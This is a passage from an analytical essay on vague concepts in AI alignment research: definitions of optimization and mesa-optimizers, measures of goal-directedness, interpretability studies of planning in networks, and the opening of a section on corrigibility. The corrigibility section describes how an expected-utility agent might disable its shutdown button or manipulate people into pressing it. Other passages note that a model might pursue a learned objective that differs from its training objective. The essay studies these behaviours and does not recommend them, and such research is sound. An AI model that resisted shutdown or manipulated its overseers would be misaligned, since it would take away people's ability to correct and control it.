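Filan granted that Yudkowsky's rule about simpler descriptions excludes the cap, but he was uncomfortable with the rule because a system that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that its source code makes easy to predict, should still count as an optimizer. I think this is the more important objection. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that his rule concerns the observer's knowledge, and that a powerful enough mind could model human beings as moving parts. But AI developers have the complete code and parameters of their networks. If a system is an optimizer only when no mechanical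 description of it works better, a network could stop being one because its developers came to understand it, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

The liver is too complicated for the rule to exclude so easily. If Filan's liver stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would suffer, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him richer. It still seems wrong to say the liver optimizes his bank balance. A commenter suggested calling such things "downstream" from an optimizer. Filan replied that, under the commenter's definition, the earth's crust would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

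The test also excludes some systems that do optimize. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapted a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a thermostat has a backup that takes over the moment it fails. Removing the first thermostat would leave the room just as warm, so the test doesn't count it as an optimizer, although it was regulating the temperature all along.

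### Search inside the system

In response to the bottle cap example, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines optimization by what happens inside a system. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The bottle cap has been optimized but is not an optimizer, because it does no such search. Its designer did the search by considering various tools for keeping water in a bottle.

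"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training procedure the base optimizer. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word the paper takes as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective is the mesa-objective. The paper compares training to evolution, as Soares did. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, but humans also plan in pursuit of their own ends. The paper presents this as an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny.

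In a simpler example, a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in training. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, a network that had learned to reach red things would navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors.

But this failure does not require search. A network with only a trained reflex for moving toward red would end up at the same objects. Hubinger and colleagues focused on search because they assumed that a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective, even in unfamiliar situations. In a footnote, they called this assumption reasonable but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Their definition therefore makes it much clearer which systems count as optimizers than why those systems are the ones to worry about.

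Even the first part is clear only for programs that people wrote. If a program lists ten plans, scores each and chooses the one with the highest score, we can point to the search and the objective. A trained network contains only patterns of numerical activity, so a researcher has to decide which patterns count as candidate plans and which, if any, count as an objective.

### Selection and control

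Demski thought the new definition covered only half of the subject. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he separated two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process makes a candidate, evaluates it and tries again, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt, and everything it does along the way counts. His main example of control was a heat-seeking missile, which cannot try several routes and keep the best.

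This distinction explains why the baseline was so troublesome. In a selection process, the candidates are explicitly available, so we can compare the chosen one with one picked at random. A missile takes only one path, so to measure how small a target it hit, we have to imagine other flights, perhaps with the fins stuck or moving at random, and decide how likely each was. Demski called this situation very subjective.

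A system can combine the two kinds. A chess program has to play each game well, which is control, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, which is selection. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers the chess program and excludes thermostats, plants and probably missiles. Demski thought the definition might leave out something dangerous, because a network could steer powerfully toward a bad result without any internal search. Such a network could be severely misaligned even though it would not plan a betrayal.

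He then tried to say exactly how selection and control differ, and found a counterexample to each attempt:

- Selection processes might be those with perfect feedback about each candidate. But the standard method for training neural networks gets noisy feedback and still seems to be selection.
- Control processes might be those in which early choices affect later options. But a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds has a control problem, because every pull costs money, although no pull changes the odds.
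- Control might be optimization in live use, where each result matters, and selection optimization in advance. He liked this best, but natural selection is obviously selection and every generation of it is live.

He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system, and said that he was probably still somewhat confused. His distinction is useful anyway, because when someone asks whether a network optimizes, we can now ask whether they mean selection or control.

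### Systems that return to their course

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defined an *optimizing system* instead of looking for an optimizer. An optimizing system is a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

His first example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly improving it. Overwriting the guess halfway through only delays the answer, whereas similar interference would make most programs crash or give a wrong result. A building site with its workers is also an optimizing system, because if a vandal knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again.

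A sealed bottle of water does not meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system. The water starts and stays inside, so it does not move from a large set of configurations to a smaller one, and a molecule placed outside does not return. Flint counted a person earning money, together with the economy, as an optimizing system, but rejected the question of whether the person's liver does the optimizing, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

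The definition includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepted this and treated optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can then overcome a barrier placed in the ball's way. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also give the system a different target, which no tiny change could do for the ball alone.

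In a review published with the essay, the reviewer pointed out that this definition describes what mathematicians call an attractor, as Flint had said himself. The reviewer's main complaint was that the definition omits learning, which lets an agent steer many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore learning and speak only of the risks of optimization, we have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which require quite different solutions from the risks of AI.

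Flint's definition also still depends on a choice of baseline. Flint says that balls bouncing around a billiard table are not an optimizing system, because a nudge changes where they stop. This is true if we describe the table only by the balls' positions. If we include their speeds, the table does count as an optimizing system, because the states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny fraction of the possible states, and friction brings the table there from nearly any start, however often we nudge a ball. His satellite example has a similar problem. He first denies that an orbiting satellite is an optimizing system, since it does not return to its old orbit after a push, but later uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a system cycling within its target set.

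### The same cases under each definition

The table applies five tests to the same eight cases. An asterisk marks a verdict I inferred from a definition because its author did not discuss the case.

| Case | Better than if absent | Improbable result, no simpler description | Internal search | Selection or control | Robust movement to a small target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | yes | no | no | neither | no |
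| Liver, for bank balance | yes | probably yes | no* | not for this objective* | question rejected |
| Ball in a valley | yes* | no* | no* | neither* | yes, weakly |
| Thermostat | yes* | depends on the observer* | no* | control | yes* |
| Tree | yes* | depends on the observer* | no | control | yes |
| Image classifier | yes* | depends on the observer* | generally no | neither* | no |
| Evolution | yes* | yes* | yes, roughly | selection | yes, for life on earth |
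| Chess program with search | yes* | yes | yes | both | yes* |

Every definition after the first column excludes the bottle cap and includes the chess program. The definitions disagree most about the thermostat and the tree. This disagreement matters for AI because a trained network might steer toward a result the way a tree grows toward its full height, through many local responses and without comparing plans. Whether such a network "optimizes" depends on which definition a researcher has in mind.

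### Looking for search inside networks

In 2019, nobody had a clear example of a network that had learned by itself to plan toward a goal. Some of the best evidence of such planning since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in component for predicting the effects of moves. Earlier definitions of planning assumed such a component, so the researchers wrote a new one, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by the plans when it acts.

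The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity and predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The researchers then made levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern pointing toward the long route. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

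So the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it also evaluates them is less direct. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the plan the probes read became more accurate, and in some examples an initial plan ran into an obstacle and then changed.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found that a network of the same design represents its actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They sorted the network's 96 internal channels into 59 path channels, which store planned paths, and 37 others, which do not. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the others. Doing the same to 37 randomly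 chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the dead end. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network they studied seems to generate candidate paths and choose among them, but it is harder to say whether it explicitly represents an objective. They argue that the activity in the path channels works somewhat like a score for each move. But the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, and nothing in those channels records the length of a path. The network prefers short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers describe this as a harmless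 difference between the learned objective and the training objective. One could equally say that the preference for short paths is a side effect of how the search runs rather than part of a represented objective. They also describe a mesa-optimizer more loosely than the 2019 definition does, as an AI that learns to pursue goals by internal reasoning, which requires neither search nor an explicit objective. I would call the network a mesa-optimizer, but the case is less clear than their conclusion suggests.

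Language models, which write text one word or word fragment at a time, have been harder to interpret. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When the experimenters suppressed the internal features for "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model had represented the rhyme in advance, and this affected what it wrote.

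Other researchers had counted a model as planning whenever a probe could read a future word from its activity. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, objected that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to write both the later word and a context that suits that word. One of their tests used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features for the planned word made models get "an" wrong more often, and amplifying those features drastically improved models that had failed.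 For rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom adapted the middle of a line to the planned rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separates information that a model holds from information that it uses. In the larger models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models still drew on the earlier word they had to rhyme with.

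By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This conflicts with Ma and Rui less than it seems to, because the two papers use different tests. *What's the plan?* tests whether changing a model's internal activity alters both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, whereas Ma and Rui test whether the model has moved the information to the line break. "Planning" is starting to have the same problem as "optimization". None of these definitions requires a model to compare or score alternatives, so a model could pass all these tests without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

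Work on search itself is closer to that sense. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that searches a graph. With *k* layers, it looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead (5 steps for five layers, 33 for eight). The paper proves that training on suitably chosen worked examples can produce this network. This shows that ordinary training can find a search procedure, but not that it usually does.

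Chess networks show how hard it is to tell from behaviour whether a system is searching. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is trained to match the moves that a separate search program explored most, so it would play as if it were searching even if it had only memorized good habits. Earlier work had found signs of look-ahead inside this network, and the newer paper reports that learned preferences among moves can override that look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also investigates whether such networks plan or mainly match patterns.

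These researchers mostly did not need the clarified concept of optimization. Bush and colleagues adapted their account of planning from reinforcement learning and noted its similarity to one in neuroscience, and Hanna and Ameisen based theirs on the rabbit experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues used "mesa-optimizer" to explain why their result mattered, but they could have erased the same channels and measured the same drop without the term. The concept was of some use to them because it gave them a reason to look inside a Sokoban network for a goal that differs from the training reward, but it did not specify what to measure.

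The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses "mesa-optimizer" for a model that performs an optimization by itself, and mentions search by planning only as an example. Students are therefore learning a looser meaning of the term than Hubinger and colleagues gave it.

### How much of the vagueness is gone

Researchers have permanently resolved some ambiguities. The bottle cap example shows that a thing can produce an unusually good result without optimizing. Researchers can also distinguish the objective used in training from an objective that the trained network pursues, and a search inside a system from the system's success in steering the world. These distinctions came mostly from counterexamples rather than a finished definition, so in that respect the work resembles Hare's criticism of Faraday more than Einstein's definition of simultaneity.

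How much a system optimizes depends on the baseline used for comparison. Yudkowsky needs the probabilities of outcomes without optimization, Demski needs the paths that a controller could have taken, and Flint needs a list of variables and disturbances. Such dependence can be harmless. In Einstein's theory, simultaneity depends on the observer's motion, but there are exact rules for translating one observer's description into another's. There is no agreed rule for choosing the baseline for optimization, and the choice can change the result from 8 bits to 1. Soares's argument that stronger optimization needs more precise aiming is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how to measure the strength.

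Researchers have made the least progress on what Filan originally wanted, a definition that would let people determine from a system's mechanism whether it optimizes. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. He also thought that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation. Attempts continue, and *Order-theoretic optimization* proposes a very general mathematical definition, explicitly for the sake of deconfusion, in the hope of proving theorems that apply to many AI systems. But "search" and "explicitly represented" are still vague for the systems that matter most, and the Sokoban network shows that this vagueness can affect whether a system counts as an optimizer even after researchers have traced much of its mechanism.

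For Laudan, vagueness comes in degrees, so a partial reduction can still count as progress. Here the reduction benefits the theory of learned optimization, whose central claim used to be that a trained network might optimize for the wrong thing. That claim is now divided into two. The first is about internal search, and the Sokoban network is good evidence for it. The second is that search makes a network pursue one objective consistently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues assumed this second claim, and none of these experiments tested it directly.

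## Vagueness in the concept of goal-directedness

Before anyone can test whether a network pursues one objective consistently, somebody has to say what it would mean for a system to have no objective. This is hard because even a stone rolling down a hill can be described as maximizing a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, so we can pick the one that gives 1 to the exact path the stone took and 0 to every other path. We can do the same for a person who trips on a kerb. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that whatever a system does, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had also discussed this point.

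This triviality problem affects a well-known argument about AI risk, which holds that a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both are useful for most goals. If every system has a goal, the argument wrongly predicts that stones will gather resources and avoid shutdown, so it needs a concept of goal that excludes some systems. Because the argument depends on this concept, the problem meets Laudan's requirement that a conceptual problem belong to a theory.

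Asking what a system would do in other situations helps a little, because one utility function then has to fit all of that behaviour. But a utility function can reward the system for the particular action it takes in each situation, so if any utility function is allowed, every system that behaves predictably has a goal.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an answer based on prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, summarize two of his strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is made. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. According to Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, the condition for taking the intentional stance is that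 it predicts better than the physical stance. Someone who takes it toward a chess program need not believe that the program really wants anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance is a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implications.

The stone's made-up utility function now fails, because we have to know the path before we can write the function down. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't work either, because we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly. The Go program AlphaGo, by contrast, includes a network that proposes moves and plays well even without any search. A mechanical description of this network is a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can learn a lot about its moves from the short description "it wants to win". A system can therefore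 have a goal in Dennett's sense without being an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires internal search.

Thermostats are a borderline case of goal-directedness because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behavior.

Dennett's idea has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's rule about shorter descriptions. Under either one, a network could lose its goal merely because its developers learned to predict it mechanically.

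### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues used the two stances to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. A "device" is anything described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is anything described by a goal it pursues more or less competently. Let *A* be the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed actions, and *D* the probability that the device descriptions give to them. If we start with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is *A* / (*A* + *D*), by Bayes' rule.

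They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made a wrong move. Each possible device reacted only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation fit far better. It also fit better when the triangle followed the walls, although an observer might have said it wanted to avoid them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 900 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The triangle even counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because so few paths get there at all.

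In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. The device explanation was far better when Orseau and colleagues considered only agents that kept the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation was far better once they allowed agents to change goals occasionally. The path was the same both times, so the result depended on which kinds of goal the observer considered.

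Whether a system counts as goal-directed can also depend on how the observer weighs simplicity. Orseau and colleagues considered weighting descriptions by their length and by how long they take to run. Everything may then look like an agent, because a device description is penalized for any planning it contains, whereas an agent description is not. They suggested doubling the penalty on complicated goals to compensate. This may be sensible, but Dennett's idea doesn't imply that the right factor is two.

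Orseau and colleagues accepted that the result is subjective, and wrote that every physical system can be described in either way. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later attempt to put Dennett's stance into mathematics, goes further, arguing that a given system generally has many different interpretations as an agent. It also questions whether tests of this kind can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), adds that relatively little is formally required for us to treat a system as if it updated its beliefs rationally. Attributing beliefs to a system therefore risks being trivial, as attributing goals does.

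### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection in *Discovering Agents*, where they define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe seems ideally suited to stopping the water if we look only at what it does, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

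Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. We can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If it starts going left, it has adapted. We can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose, and see whether it starts choosing the side where the cheese usually isn't.

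A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goals from its means of achieving them. We change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies all the decisions and goals in a system. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, which few real systems do.

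The definition exposed a mistake in an earlier safety argument. Some researchers worry that a system that recommends online content will push people toward extreme opinions, because extreme people click more predictably. An earlier paper, which shared an author with *Discovering Agents*, proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. The paper concluded from a diagram of the system that it would then have no incentive to influence opinions, but the diagram left out where the user model came from. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that such models are usually fitted to past clicks. If recommendations changed people in a different way, the past clicks and the model fitted to them would be different, and the system would learn to recommend different things. It would thus be adapting to how it influences people.

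This is a good result for a conceptual clarification, because it corrected a conclusion that people might have relied on. But the definition also has awkward consequences. Under the definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching on the heater even if somebody had converted the heater into a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a network trained by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent once its parameters are frozen, but the training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It is inconvenient for safety, though, because people will deploy the frozen network and want to know what that network will do.

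Language models complicate this further because we can tell a model in its instructions that an action now has a different effect, and it may change its behaviour without retraining. Whether a frozen language model is an agent may therefore depend on how we inform it of the change.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returned to prediction and also identified a weakness in the causal definition. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only if somebody has labelled certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms, and we can describe the same mouse with or without these labels.

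Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a matter of degree. It tells us how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function *U* than by guessing at random. The formula is:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ in *M*(*U*) of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *x*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action *d* in each situation *x*, and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. *M*(*U*) is the set of model policies that contains, for every average utility a system could achieve, high or low, the most random policy that achieves exactly that utility. We use the most random policy because choosing any other would mean assuming something about the system beyond its pursuit of *U*.

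When there is only one decision, each model policy chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more reliably. To calculate MEG, we find the β whose policy best predicts the real system and subtract the score of a random guess from that policy's score.

Suppose a mouse can go toward some cheese or away from it, and goes toward it 90% of the time. The best model policy also goes toward it 90% of the time. With logarithms to base two, its average score is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.47. A random guess scores log ½ = −1, so the difference is 0.53 bits. For a mouse that always goes toward the cheese, the difference is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, and for one that chooses at random, it is 0. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example goes toward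 the cheese 80% of the time, which gives 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues noted this and suggested that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

The measure has some good properties. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and no system scores above zero for a goal it cannot affect. The measure therefore rules out some claims about goals, such as the claim that a mouse is goal-directed toward tomorrow's weather.

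But the triviality problem remains. If the utility function can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility function depend only on chosen outcomes that exclude the actions. They concede that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would not be very informative. Writing text is most of what a language model does, so we have to decide which effects of the text to measure instead. If we overlook the effect the system is aiming at, the score will be misleadingly low.

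An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. They scored policies in a small grid world with a goal square and a cliff. A policy that usually took the best action but acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the reward built into the grid world. The same policy scored 26.1 when they searched for the utility function that best predicted it.

The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose we describe the mouse more finely, so that it can walk, trot or run toward the cheese, or go away from it. It now has four actions, and a random mouse gets the cheese three times out of four. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores log ⅓ − log ¼, or 0.42 bits, instead of 1, even though its behavior hasn't changed. This is partly reasonable, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when success is easy. But a mouse's movements don't come divided into a definite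 number of actions, so the score depends on how we choose to divide them.

Comparing the system with a random guess solves the problem of developers who learn to predict their networks mechanically, because the developers' knowledge no longer affects the score. But it also makes the rock count as goal-directed again. If we treat the rock's size as a decision with eight options, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of 3 bits for the goal of stopping the water. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from accidental ones, but they left this to future work.

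### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models use the abilities they have. Tom Everitt had worked on both of the previous measures, but this one is different again. It separates goal-directedness from competence, so a system that tries hard and fails can still be fully goal-directed. The score is

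(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of its abilities − random performance)

so 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities and 0 that it did no better than chance.

The table compares this score with MEG for the two-action mouse, assuming that the mouse is able to get the cheese every time.

| Goes toward the cheese | MEG, in bits | Everitt and colleagues' score |
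|---|---|---|
| always | 1 | 1 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| half the time | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 | −0.8 |
| never | 1 | −1 |

If the mouse has poor eyesight and cannot do better than 90%, its second score for 90% rises from 0.8 to 1, while its MEG stays at 0.53.

To estimate what models could do, Everitt and colleagues divided larger tasks into parts and tested each part separately. The tasks were simulated in text and involved three to five blocks. In the first task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It did not know their heights, but could measure them as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The third also required the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance of an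 irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of these elements. Everitt and colleagues then simulated how well each model would have done on the whole task if it had performed every part as well as it did in isolation.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

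The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This is the best evidence that the score reflects something about the models and not just about the tasks. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues wrote that ideally there would be hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings.

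A low score is also ambiguous because the test covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish tasks promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal very effectively. A low score could therefore mean that a model has weak goals or that it has a strong goal nobody asked it to pursue, and the second possibility worries alignment researchers most.

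Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore looked inside a model as well. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids of various sizes to reach a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger and more maze-like grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspected that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

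They then used probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues took this as a sign that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. The idea is good, since whether an action serves a goal depends on what the system believes. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be by chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so many wrong moves would count as right even in a badly mistaken reconstruction. Overall, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed grids slightly less well than the real ones, and altering the internal activity did not reliably change what the model did.

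*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) investigates whether attributing beliefs to language models, the other half of the intentional stance, helps us predict what they will do in new circumstances. It finds that models' stated probabilities measure their beliefs relatively well, especially in highly capable models. A test of goals that also used such measurements might avoid mistaking a model's ignorance for indifference to a goal.

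Other recent work has divided the concept into parts. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) score systems on five criteria drawn from American case law and philosophical writing about intent: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. They leave further validation of the test to future work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, treats intentionality as only one component of goal-directed behaviour, alongside the complexity of a system's goals, how well it carries them out, its resilience and its adaptability.

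### Solved or made explicit

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. This is too strong if it means that the measurements are a matter of taste. Two people who agree on the available actions, the outcomes that count and the baseline will calculate the same MEG for the same mouse. But people may well disagree about those choices, and the formulas provide no way to settle the disagreement.

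Where to draw the boundary of the system is another such choice, and it matters in practice for language models. Everitt and colleagues tested models with no extra software around them. A short program could make the same model measure every block ten times before it builds anything. The model and program together would probably score higher than the model alone, although the model itself had not changed. Companies usually sell such combinations rather than bare models, so we may learn little about a product from its model's score.

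Much of the vagueness in "goal-directed" therefore remains, but it is now explicit. This is an improvement because people who disagree about whether a language model has goals can now find out whether they disagree about its behaviour, its beliefs, which outcomes matter or the system's boundary. The triviality problem is also partly solved, since some systems score zero once we fix the outcomes and exclude the actions.

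These experiments have helped the argument about resources and shutdown less. It depends on a kind of goal-directedness that makes systems gather resources and resist shutdown, and none of the experiments tested whether systems with higher scores do so more often. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) tries to make this connection. It measures how close a system is to an ideal agent that balances curiosity with empowerment, and reports that this ideal accounts for self-preservation and acquiring resources. But empowerment is roughly the ability to affect one's own future, so an agent that seeks it will seek resources almost by definition, which comes close to what Laudan called circularity.

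## Inconsistency among the requirements of corrigibility

Researchers would like to build a capable AI system that pursues a goal and still lets people stop it, even if almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to state exactly what such a system would have to do, and found no design that met all their requirements at once.

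They call a system corrigible if it does four things. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. To get something they could treat mathematically, Soares and colleagues then narrowed the subject to a shutdown button. They assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two so that:

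1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes the utility function for normal operation.

A simple program can meet all five requirements because it cannot interfere with its shutdown button. They become difficult to meet for an agent that could disable the button, talk people out of pressing it, or build a helper without one.

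### Too little or too much for shutdown

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4, and the programmers press the button half the time. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. If it disables the button, it gets 10. It would still disable the button if doing so reduced its utility by less than 3.

The programmers could make shutdown more attractive by raising its value to 12. Leaving the button alone then yields 11 and pressing it yields 12, so the agent wants the button pressed. If it cannot reach the button itself, it might do something alarming to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept an agent of this kind and so give up the third requirement. They argue that the manipulation problem is not so serious, and that wanting shutdown works as a tripwire, because a system that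 escaped human control would turn itself off instead of harming anyone. However, such an agent does useful work only while people keep the button out of its reach.

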